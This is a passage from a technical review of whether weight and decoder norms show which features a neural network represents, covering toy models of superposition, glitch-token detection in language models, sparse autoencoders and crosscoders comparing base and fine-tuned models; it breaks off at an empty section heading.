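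For a larger example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. By the norm test, the network represents all 50 features. Their theorem guarantees recovery of every input with up to three active features, but not of every input with four. In one illustration, the network still identifies six active features correctly, because that combination causes less interference than the worst one.

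Inputs as bad as the worst case are rare in large networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a network with evenly spread vectors and small overlaps identifies the active features with high probability when their expected number is below a limit of order m/log n. The number of active features must be below a limit of order √m for the network to succeed on every input. Their guarantee for random inputs also weakens as the shortest vector in the network gets shorter.

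This standard doesn't account for how reliably a decoder could work with noise. If only one feature is active at a time, a thousand unit vectors spread around a circle meet the standard, because each overlaps with itself slightly more than with its neighbours. The true signal exceeds the largest false one by only about 0.00002 (own calculation), so even a little noise would cause errors. The standard also doesn't account for how accurately the network recovers a feature's value. Eight features in a plane meet it for the same reason, although the network recovers them poorly when their values vary between 0 and 1.

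### What a recovery test costs

Unlike computing the norm, testing recovery requires the true feature values, a sample of the data, a decoder and a tolerance. The choice of sample, decoder or tolerance can change the result. In Bal's network, the average feature passes with a tolerance of 30% but fails with a tolerance of 20%.

The decoder is the hardest choice to justify. The network's own decoder shows what the network returns, but another decoder might recover more. Allowing any decoder solves this in principle, though nobody can try them all. Recovering the feature with any decoder proves that the information is there, but failing to recover it may only mean that the decoder was the wrong choice.

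Shi and colleagues therefore separate two claims that people often combine when they call a feature "represented". The weaker claim is that some decoder estimates the feature better than a guess that ignores the hidden vector. The stronger claim is that a decoder of a stated kind reaches a stated accuracy. In the toy model with independent features, a norm of exactly zero rules out both claims. A norm near one usually supports the weaker claim, but testing the stronger one requires measuring the decoder's accuracy.

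Recovery is easy to measure in the toy model because researchers generate the data themselves. Computing the norms is still a useful first step, because it requires only the weights, takes one calculation per feature, and identifies the vectors that training has shrunk to almost zero. Researchers can then measure recovery for the remaining features and use the overlaps between their vectors to help explain why some are recovered poorly.

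## Can a feature have a small norm and still be used?

A network can still use a feature with a short embedding vector if it reads the feature back with a long one, as in the example from Kunin and colleagues with weights of 0.1 and 10. A norm of 0.1 is small only relative to some fixed scale. The toy model has such a scale because it uses the same matrix to write and to read, and its target is the input itself.

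A feature's best norm depends on what the network is meant to compute. The network of Scherlis and colleagues computes Σ v_i x_i² instead of copying its input, and the best gain for a feature with its own dimension is v_i. A feature with v_i = 0.04 has a best norm of 0.2, the square root of its gain (own calculation). It would fail the cut-off of 1/2 even though the network uses it exactly as the task requires.

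### What tied weights rule out

Rotating or reflecting the hidden space leaves the toy model's outputs unchanged. If the embedding vectors span the hidden space, no other change of hidden coordinates M keeps WᵀW the same, because (MW)ᵀ(MW) = WᵀW requires MᵀM to be the identity (own calculation). Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so every version of the network with the same WᵀW has the same embedding norms.

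Now suppose that the network reads with a separate matrix V, whose column V_i is the read vector of feature i:

x' = ReLU(VᵀWx + b)

For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W with MW and V with (M⁻¹)ᵀV without changing any output, because the two changes cancel in VᵀW. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use this freedom to describe all the two-layer linear networks that solve a given task. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) proves that a linear layer inside a deeper network has the same freedom.

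In a two-dimensional example, two features each have their own axis, and M = diag(10, 0.1) stretches the first axis by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth. The table shows the network before and after this change (own calculation).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding vectors | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) |
| Read vectors | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.1, 0) and (0, 10) |
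| Norms | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Hidden vector for the input (0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.8) | (5, 0.08) |
| Output | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Frobenius count | 2 | 100.01 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.0 |

The first norm is now a hundred times the second, but both features are still recovered exactly. Under a cut-off of 1/2, only the first feature counts as represented, and Bal's cut-off on the squared norm gives the same result. Both features pass Elimadi's cut-off of 0.01, but M = diag(1000, 0.001) would bring the second norm below that too. No cut-off is low enough to include every feature that can be recovered, because M can make any embedding vector arbitrarily short.

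Overlaps between vectors also depend on the scale. If the two perpendicular vectors start at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the same M moves them to (7.07, 0.07) and (7.07, −0.07), which are about one degree apart. Their feature dimensionality falls from 1 to 1/2, but the new read vectors still separate them perfectly (own calculation).

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) states that any statistic we interpret as a property of what a network computes must stay the same when we rewrite the network without changing its function. The norm meets this requirement in the tied model but not in the untied one.

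How much rescaling distorts a measure depends on the measure and the strength of the rescaling. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) reports a test on ten networks with 32 hidden units, trained to compute parity. Rescaling the units by factors between 0.5 and 2, and undoing this in the output weights, changed a measure of how indirect the representation's path was during training by 2.4% on average. Rotations did not change it. The same range of factors can change the ratio between two features' norms fourfold (own calculation).

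### The product of the write and read vectors

The solution is to measure writing and reading together. Shi and colleagues split the linear readout of feature i into a signal, (V_i · W_i) x_i, and false signals from the other features, (V_i · W_j) x_j, plus any noise. The network multiplies the feature's value by V_i · W_i, then adds the bias and applies the ReLU to produce the output. With tied weights, this factor equals the squared norm, so it extends the gain to networks with separate weights.

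M does not change this product. In the example, the products are 10 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 10, both equal to 1. The cut-offs carry over if we square them, so a norm of 1/2 becomes a product of 0.25. To measure interference, we use V_i · W_j instead of W_i · W_j. V_i · W_j can differ from V_j · W_i, so one feature can interfere with another even if the second does not interfere with the first.

The pentagon shows that the write norm can mislead even when it is exactly one. Suppose five unit vectors form a pentagon, the readout is linear, and the features are independent with mean zero and equal variance. By Shi and colleagues' bounds, reading with the same five vectors leaves a total error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature, while the best separate readout leaves 3 times that variance.

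This best readout uses the same directions but with read vectors of length 0.4, so the product of the read and write norms is 0.4 while the write norm stays at 1. A tied network can produce the same outputs by shortening all its vectors to 0.63, the square root of 0.4 (own calculation). The two networks compute the same function with different read and write norms, and only the product of those norms is the same.

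A feature can have a product of zero and still be present in the hidden layer. For example, if its embedding vector has length one and its read vector is zero, the network never outputs the feature, but another decoder might still recover it from the hidden layer.

The leverage score from the previous section can help with this case if we compute it from the original embedding vectors, without rescaling them to length one. The score is then W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W_i, which no invertible M changes. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, it is the share of a feature's variance that the best linear decoder can recover from the hidden vector, which is 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon (own calculation). The product instead describes what this network returns from the same hidden vector.

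### Can a penalty fix the scale?

The reconstruction loss alone does not determine which of the equivalent versions of an untied network training reaches, but a penalty on the weights does. In the example above, the squared weights in both matrices total 4 before the change and about 200 after it (own calculation), so a penalty strongly favours the first version. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same norms. Their result assumes a hidden layer at least as wide as the input or the output, so it does not cover the toy model's bottleneck. For linear networks that copy their input, Kunin and colleagues also found that a penalty ties the weights.

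Other ways of fixing the scale lead to other norms. Braun and colleagues also describe the solutions that minimize the size of the hidden activity and the read weights. These solutions lose the least accuracy when random noise disturbs the weights. For a network that copies uncorrelated features with mean zero, their formula makes each embedding norm proportional to q^(−1/4), where q is the sum of the feature's squared values over the data. If one feature is a hundred times rarer than another and their values are the same size, its embedding vector is about 3.2 times as long (own calculation). The network reproduces both features perfectly, so the difference in norm reflects only how often they occur.

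### A ReLU in the hidden layer

A ReLU in the hidden layer removes most of the freedom to change coordinates, because rotating the hidden vector before the ReLU changes which values it sets to zero. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* proves that the only remaining changes are reordering the hidden units (neurons) and multiplying each by a positive number. But M = diag(10, 0.1) multiplies each neuron by a positive number, so the norms of an untied network are still arbitrary.

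Adding neurons also changes the norms. Braun and colleagues list two ways to do this without affecting the output. The first is to add a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Its incoming weights can take any values, so it can lengthen any feature's embedding vector. The second is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Duplicating every neuron increases all norms by about 41% (own calculation).

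Elhage and colleagues met this problem in their own paper, in a network that has to compute something instead of copying. Its target is the absolute value of each feature, and active features are uniform between −1 and 1:

h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y' = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

They no longer use column norms here. They write that one can't just study the columns of W_1, because the network learns the two matrices independently, or just the product of the two matrices, because of the hidden ReLU.

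The product fails for a trained network with three features and six neurons. The network gives each feature two neurons, one computing ReLU(x_i) and the other ReLU(−x_i), and adds their outputs. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are both 1, so the ordinary product is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the network computes the feature's absolute value exactly. Counting only the active neurons gives 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, which are the correct slopes of |x_i| (own calculation). Elhage and colleagues suspect that treating positive and negative values as separate features would recover much of the earlier simplicity, but they use a different approach.

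To study neurons instead of feature vectors, Toy Models of Superposition draws each neuron's incoming weights as a stack of bars, one per feature, and also draws the network as a graph. More than one bar in a stack means that several features share the neuron. The paper first rescales every neuron so that its largest incoming weight has size 1, because otherwise the bar heights would be arbitrary. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron serves a single feature when the data are dense, and neurons start to share features when the data are sparse enough.

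Some of the shared neurons give features very unequal weights. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1/2 for two features, and outgoing weights of 1/2 and 2. The table shows what this neuron alone contributes (own calculation).

| Active input | Neuron | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature at 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (false) |
| Second feature at −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (false) | 1 |

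The second feature has a quarter of the first one's incoming weight, but the network recovers both at full size. Rescaling the neuron can't explain the difference, because it multiplies both incoming weights by the same factor. The difference reduces error in the first feature's output but increases it in the second's. Another neuron then suppresses the false 4, and the final ReLU sets any negative remainder to zero. A small incoming weight can therefore be part of how a trained network uses a feature.

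Tying the weights again restores the norm's scale, even with a hidden ReLU. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses such a network and keeps the original test, counting a feature as represented when its norm is about 1 and as unrepresented when it is well below 1. But a norm of 1 does not guarantee a gain of 1, because when a feature is active alone with a positive value, only the positive entries of its embedding vector pass the hidden ReLU. For example, a feature with the vector (0.6, −0.8) has a norm of 1 but a gain of 0.36 (own calculation).

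### Features of different sizes

With tied weights and a copying target, the ideal gain is 1 regardless of the size of a feature's values. Their size still affects which features get a long vector, because the loss sums squared errors. If a feature's values are *k* times as large, the same relative error adds *k*² times as much to the loss, just as if the feature's importance were multiplied by *k*².

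Large features can also swamp small ones. Suppose two embedding vectors of length one have an overlap of 0.1, and one feature has the value 6 when fully active and the other 0.2. The large feature then adds a false signal of 0.6 to the small one's output, three times the small feature's full value. The small feature adds only 0.02 to the large one's output, a three-hundredth of the large feature's full value (own calculation). The norms don't show this difference, because both are one.

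Elimadi built a data set with these two sizes to explain a finding in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to maximize the network's error, and adversarial training includes such inputs in the training data. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, giving equal weight to normal inputs and to inputs changed by 10% of their length. Adversarial training lowered the Frobenius count per dimension, their measure of superposition.

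A lower Frobenius count could mean that the network drops some features or shortens all the vectors, so Elimadi looked at the individual norms. At all four sparsity levels he tested, from S = 0.78 to S = 0.90, adversarial training on 100 identical features left more norms below his cut-off of 0.01 than standard training did. He chose this range because the difference appears there consistently. He reports that both kinds of network drop most features when S is 0.7 or less and keep all of them when S is 0.98 or more.

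In the second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust. He multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust, meaning that a small attack can disrupt them. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The network with standard training dropped none at S = 0.88 and S = 0.90. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features.

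### Robustness or size?

The comparison with standard training is good evidence that the attacks matter, because small features alone did not cause any norm to fall below 0.01 at these two sparsity levels. The experiment cannot show why the attacks had this effect, because the non-robust features are by construction the small ones and so differ from the robust features in two relevant ways. The table uses S = 0.9, where active values lie between 0.9 and 1 before the multiplication. The attack size and the error from dropping a feature are this report's own calculations.

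| | 30 "robust" features | 70 "non-robust" features |
|---|---|---|
| Value when active | 5.4 to 6 | 0.18 to 0.2 |
| Largest attack on one feature, relative to its full value | 0.16 | 4.7 |
| Relative error from dropping one feature | 900 | 1 |
| Dropped after standard training | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped after adversarial training | 0 | 70 |

The small features are easy to attack, since the allowed change is almost five times their full value. Dropping them also adds little error, since their squared errors count 900 times less than those of the large features. Dropping all 70 adds less than a tenth as much error as dropping one large feature (own calculation). The norms correctly show which features the network dropped, but not whether it dropped them because they are easy to attack or because they are small.

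The first experiment makes the explanation less certain. Its features were identical, so none was more robust than another by design, but adversarial training still made the network drop more of them. The effect therefore does not require a separate class of non-robust features.

The link between robustness and size is an assumption. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the source of the distinction, calls a feature robust if it still helps predict the correct label after an attack. Size isn't part of that definition, and the toy model has no labels. Elimadi takes the difference in size from *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), where Li and Li assume that robust features are stronger and then prove what follows for a small image classifier.

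Li and Li also assume that the weaker, non-robust features appear in so many parts of an image that together they outweigh the strong ones. They compare the two groups by raising each value to a power of at least 3 and adding up the results. Elimadi represents this assumption with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones, which is far too few weak features to make up for the difference in size. With a power of 3, Elimadi's multipliers add up to 6,480 for the strong features and 0.56 for the weak ones (own calculation).

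A feature can pass the cut-off even if the network returns almost none of its value. Elimadi reports how many norms fall on each side of the cut-off but not the norms themselves, so it is unclear whether the network with standard training uses the features with small norms.

He also argues that the dropped features were the ones with harmful interference, but he measures this after scaling all embedding vectors to the same length. This makes a vector shorter than 0.01 at least a hundred times longer, so its measured overlaps are much larger than any interference it causes in the actual network (own calculation).

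Elimadi calls his two groups an approximation and notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the groups' sizes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also reports that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features. If so, his explanation doesn't hold in every case.

One could distinguish between the two explanations by weighting the small features' errors 900 times as heavily in the loss and leaving the attack unchanged. Losing a small feature would then increase the loss as much as losing a large one, but an attack could still overwhelm the small feature. If adversarial training still dropped the same 70 features, their low weight in the loss could not be the reason.

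## Does the test carry over to language models?

Unlike the toy model, a language model comes with no list of features. It has vectors for tokens and neurons, but none labelled "floppy ear" or "Martin Luther King". Before measuring a norm, researchers have to decide what counts as a feature and which vector represents it. Some use the model's vocabulary, which is at least a known list. Others train a second network to find recurring directions in the model's activations.

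### Tokens as features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an input vector, which represents it in the hidden space, and an output vector V_i, which the model uses to score it as the next token. The score is the dot product of V_i with the model's final hidden vector h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, as the toy model does, and others learn two separate sets.

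Liu, Liu and Gore, who used the cut-off of 1/2 in their toy experiments, treat each token as one feature, so n is the vocabulary size, more than fifty thousand, while m is at most a few thousand. They measured the output vectors of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Even the shortest output vector in each model had a norm above zero. They conclude that the models represent every token and are therefore in strong superposition.

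This requirement is much weaker than a norm above 1/2. A stricter cut-off would be hard to justify, because nothing in a language model's training drives these norms towards one.

### Why a softmax sets no target norm

The toy model must return each feature at its original size, and with tied weights this puts the norm near one. A language model's loss, called cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Liu, Liu and Gore consider a simple case in which h has length one and points exactly along the correct token's output vector. That token's score is then its norm, ‖V_i‖. If all the other output vectors are perpendicular to it, the loss is

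L = ln(1 + (n − 1) e^(−‖V_i‖))

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a norm of 1 gives a loss of 9.8, only slightly better than the 10.8 from a uniform guess. A norm of 10 gives a loss of 1.2, and a norm of 20 gives 0.0001 (own calculation).

In this case a longer vector always gives a lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the uncertainty of language limits the length. "I like" can continue with "cats" or "dogs", and if the output vectors were too long, almost every hidden vector would put nearly all the probability on a single token. Typical norms should then depend on the language rather than on the width of the model. The average norms they measured change little with model size, as this predicts.

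Even a norm of zero would not show that a token is missing. Adding the same vector to all the output vectors changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding −V_k therefore gives token k a norm of zero without changing any prediction (own calculation). This doesn't work for models with tied weights, because it would also change their input embeddings.

A non-zero norm is also poor evidence that a language model uses a token. In the toy model, the network drops a feature by shrinking its vector to zero. In a language model, a token with a zero vector always has a score of zero, which may be higher than the scores of many other tokens. To make a token reliably unlikely, the model needs a vector that gives it a negative score. Liu, Liu and Gore similarly suggest that the softmax may favour non-zero vectors for unimportant tokens, which overlap negatively with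 the other vectors.

The overlaps between output vectors don't settle the question either. Liu, Liu and Gore scaled the vectors to length one and found a mean squared overlap of roughly 1/m, as in their toy models with strong superposition. But random directions also give 1/m. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with m = 768, random vectors would give 0.00130, and the lowest possible value is 0.00128 (own calculation). The measurements show that the vectors spread over the whole space, but not whether their arrangement is learned or random.

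The loss gives better evidence for superposition. Apart from a constant for each combination of model family and dataset, it scales as about m^−0.91, close to the 1/m scaling of toy models that represent all features. Liu, Liu and Gore note that the model's other layers also contribute to the loss, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model represents its tokens.

### Tokens that the model has barely seen

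Token norms do work well for finding tokens that hardly ever occur in training. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, on a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the model. When one of these tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", appears in the input, the model may produce garbled or unrelated text. Researchers call them glitch tokens.

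In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for under-trained tokens in the model's weights. For models with separate input and output vectors, they used the norm of the input vector. If a token is absent from a training step, only weight decay can change its input vector. The vector of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero or, without weight decay, keeps its starting length, which is usually small. A short vector here means that the model had no data from which to learn the token, whereas in the toy model it often means that the network had no room to represent the feature.

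Land and Bartolo can't rely on the norm to find untrained tokens in models with tied weights. The output side of the model gives every token a probability at every step, so training keeps changing the vectors of tokens that never occur. These changes push the vectors in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo compare each token's direction with the average direction of tokens known to be unused. In the toy model, by contrast, tied weights help the test by giving the norm a fixed scale.

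Both measures only rank the tokens, and Land and Bartolo give no definitive cut-off. They take the most suspicious 2%, leaving out tokens they can't test with ordinary text, and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. The table shows some of their results, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Model | Measure | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share |
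|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | Input norm | 993 | 14 | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Input norm | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Direction | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Input norm | 637 | 53 | 8% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Input norm | 993 | 178 | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | Input norm | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | Direction | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Input norm | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

Land and Bartolo say that typically 5–50% of the tokens they test are bad. The share can be low even when the measure works, because they always test 2% of the vocabulary, however many bad tokens it contains. Pythia has few bad tokens, probably because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset.

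OLMo, whose training data is public, allows a better check. Land and Bartolo prompted it with all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The 2% of tokens with the most suspicious vectors included 175 of these, or 92%, according to the paper's text (its table gives 178). A token in this group was about 46 times as likely to be confirmed as one picked at random (own calculation). The input norm also correlated strongly with how often a token occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

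These results are also relevant to the claim that language models represent all tokens. Liu, Liu and Gore found no zero norms in GPT-2 XL, among other models. Yet GPT-2 XL has at least 67 tokens that it almost never outputs, even when prompted to. These tokens have non-zero vectors in the same tied matrix as all the others.

Other researchers have relied less on norms. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two of their detectors. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of tokens in the embedding space, and its developers applied it to seven models with 182,517 tokens in total. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about its next prediction, so it doesn't depend on glitch tokens having a particular kind of vector.

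Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, identify glitch tokens from the model's behaviour alone. They ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and call it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. They find 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (17% of the vocabulary) and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B (12%). The 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the related Llama 3 8B are only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

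Land and Bartolo counted tokens that the model can hardly produce, while Tang and colleagues also counted tokens that it merely misspells or miscounts. A token may appear in the training data often enough to have a long vector, and the model may still misspell it. The norm can help find tokens missing from the training data, but it is unlikely to reveal every way a model mishandles a token.

A model can also process a token's text without using that token's vector, because other tokens can spell the same text. Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with such sequences, without changing the model, and this fixed an average of 85% of the glitch tokens in ten models. The result shows that a model can fail on one token but handle the same text in other tokens. It doesn't prove that the model already represented the text's meaning, because shorter pieces may be easier to spell and count.

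### Dictionary vectors have no natural length

Most of the features that researchers care about, such as deception or false information, aren't single tokens. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of vectors d_j and rebuilds each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j

The f_j are the activations of the dictionary entries, which researchers call latents, and only a few are non-zero for any input. The dictionary vector d_j corresponds to the embedding vector W_i in the toy model. However, the input fixes the size of x_i, while the autoencoder sets the sizes of both f_j and d_j, so it can double d_j and halve f_j without changing their product.

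Training often includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations and keeps most of them at zero. If the dictionary vectors could be any length, the autoencoder could make this penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening them and shrinking the activations to match. Most sparse autoencoders therefore fix the length. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) resets every dictionary vector to length one after each training step. By the norm test, the model would then represent all latents equally well, including any that never activate.

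The size of the activations isn't a simple substitute for the missing norm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that an L1 penalty shrinks the activations. It also warns that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent, because a more specialised latent may carry it instead. Activation size also depends on direction. A unit-length vector 60° away from the direction it has to rebuild needs twice the activation of a perfectly aligned one (own calculation).

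A more basic problem is that the dictionary itself can change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts. In their main tests, between 44% and 68% of the latents had a close match in another run. In five models, the match rate for the 50 most important latents was only 5–11%. This rate was low because a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and each run rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents. When they removed the direction before training, the match rate for the top 50 rose to at least 73% in the affected models. It is therefore worth checking that a latent appears in more than one dictionary before asking whether a model represents it.

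### Comparing two models with one dictionary

A norm can regain its meaning if there is something to compare it with. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to find out how further training changes a model. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that rebuilds the activations of two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model that developers made from it. Each latent has one activation f_j, which both models share, and two decoder vectors:

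h_base ≈ b_base + Σ_j f_j d_j,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ_j f_j d_j,chat

If we double both decoder vectors and halve the activation, the ratio of their lengths stays the same (own calculation). This ratio should indicate how much each model uses the latent. Lindsey and colleagues put it on a scale from 0 to 1, the relative decoder norm:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

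A value of 1 means the base model's vector has length zero, 0 means the chat model's vector has length zero, and 1/2 means the two vectors are equally long.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a latent as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. Latents between these ranges are in none of the three groups. The base vector of a chat-only latent can be up to a fifth as long as its chat vector, while the shorter vector of a shared latent must be at least 80% as long as the longer one (own calculation).

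This brings back the norm test in a relative form, which treats a model's decoder vector being near zero as a sign that the concept is absent from that model. Lindsey and colleagues found latents with such vectors, and the hypothesis was that they were new concepts from fine-tuning.

### How a concept can look absent when it is present

Minder and colleagues checked this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on middle-layer activations from web text and chats. The relative norms formed three clear groups, and 3,176 latents counted as chat-only. They show that these groups mostly reflect the training loss, whereas in the toy model such clear gaps would be a good reason to trust a cut-off.

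The penalty for one latent is proportional to

f_j (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This can make a concept look absent from the base model in two ways. In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty pushes both vectors towards zero, and the base vector can reach zero if the concept contributes less to the base model than to the chat model.

For an isolated latent with fixed activations, the penalty shortens both vectors by the same amount (own calculation). Suppose the correct lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty removes 0.3 from each. The crosscoder then learns lengths of 0.7 and 0. The correct lengths would give a Δ of 0.85, which is too low for a chat-only latent, but the learned lengths give 1. The weight penalty in the toy model also removed weak features completely, but it removed them from the network itself, whereas the base model still contains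 the concept that the crosscoder loses.

The second way is latent decoupling, in which other latents rebuild the concept in the base model. In the simplest case, the crosscoder learns one latent for the chat model and another for the base model that stand for the same concept and activate together. If both decoder vectors have length one, the penalty is 2f_j for a single shared latent and f_j + f_j for the separate pair, so it doesn't favour the shared version (own calculation). Minder and colleagues did find chat-only and base-only latents whose decoder vectors point in the same direction.

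### Checking the norms against the activations

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues go back to the activations of the base model. In a check they call latent scaling, they take the latent's contribution to the chat model, f_j d_chat, and look for the factor β that makes it fit the base model's activations best:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They do the same for the chat model and calculate the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. They use a ratio because features overlap. Even a concept that only the chat model has may correlate with something in the base model, which makes β_base slightly positive.

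To find out which error occurred, they fit the latent separately to the reconstruction and to the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. If the base vector shrank to zero, the concept should be in the reconstruction error. In the example above, both models have an error of 0.3 along the latent's direction, so the ratio for the error is 1 (own calculation). If other latents represent the concept instead, it should appear in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

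Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which indicates decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, which indicates complete shrinkage. The same problems appeared in crosscoders that another group had trained with an L1 penalty. A decoder norm of zero in these dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks a concept.

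### A crosscoder without the penalty

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. For each batch of inputs, it multiplies each latent's activation by the summed length of the latent's two vectors, keeps the activations with the largest products, and sets the rest to zero. They tuned both crosscoders so that about 100 latents were active at a time.

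This method does not push a useful base vector to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a separate pair of latents takes up two of the limited places and a shared latent only one (own calculation). The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. Their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios were almost zero. The relative norm now correlated strongly with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87).

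Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the predictions differed from those of the unmodified chat model. They used 512 conversations and ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder.

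In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the latents with the highest relative norms reduced the gap over the first nine tokens of a response by 50%, against 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest norms did about as well as the other half, or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half from BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder had also found important latents, but its norms did not identify them.

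The chat-only latents from BatchTopK include several for refusing harmful requests and one that activates when the user states something false. About 40% activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Minder and colleagues saw similar differences between the two crosscoders in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models trained for reasoning and medical knowledge.

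These results make the relative norm usable with BatchTopK, within limits. The researchers tested only small models, and only their middle layers. Even with all latents added, the gap to the chat model shrank by only 59% over full responses, so much of the difference lies outside the dictionary. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different inputs, so even a reliable zero doesn't show that the concept is absent from the base model.

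### When the dictionary misses the feature

A feature has a decoder norm only if the dictionary contains it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies models fine-tuned on something narrow, such as a false fact or a secret word. This fine-tuning changes the activations slightly and rarely, even when the effect on behaviour is large. A BatchTopK crosscoder uses its limited number of latents for frequent features that the base and fine-tuned models share, because these reduce the reconstruction error most. The feature that explains the new behaviour may therefore have no latent, and so no decoder norm.

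Kassem and colleagues therefore train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and use only the other 80% to predict the difference. To make the difference easier to see, they include texts with responses written by the base model or the fine-tuned model, and run both models on each text.

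They also use a slightly different relative norm:

R_base = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

Here d_ft is the fine-tuned model's decoder vector. Vectors of equal length give 1/2 on both scales, but the scales run in opposite directions and are spaced differently. A base vector one fifth as long as d_ft gives 0.9 on the scale of Lindsey and colleagues and 0.17 on this one (own calculation), so a cut-off for one scale can't be used for the other.

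This method uses the norm only to shortlist latents. For each of ten fine-tuned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, Kassem and colleagues take the three latents outside the shared group that rank as most specific to the fine-tuned model. They then add or subtract each latent's decoder vector as the model runs and test whether this strengthens or weakens the trained behaviour. They report that the method reliably finds latents that control the behaviour, while earlier crosscoders did not.

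The shortlist depends partly on how Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoder. Their extra loss rewards latents outside the shared group for having different vectors in the two models, so a large difference in norm is less surprising than in an ordinary crosscoder. The steering tests provide stronger evidence. They include steering the base model with the same vectors, because earlier work suggests that a direction for misaligned behaviour can exist before fine-tuning and only become active afterwards.

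### Counting features from activations

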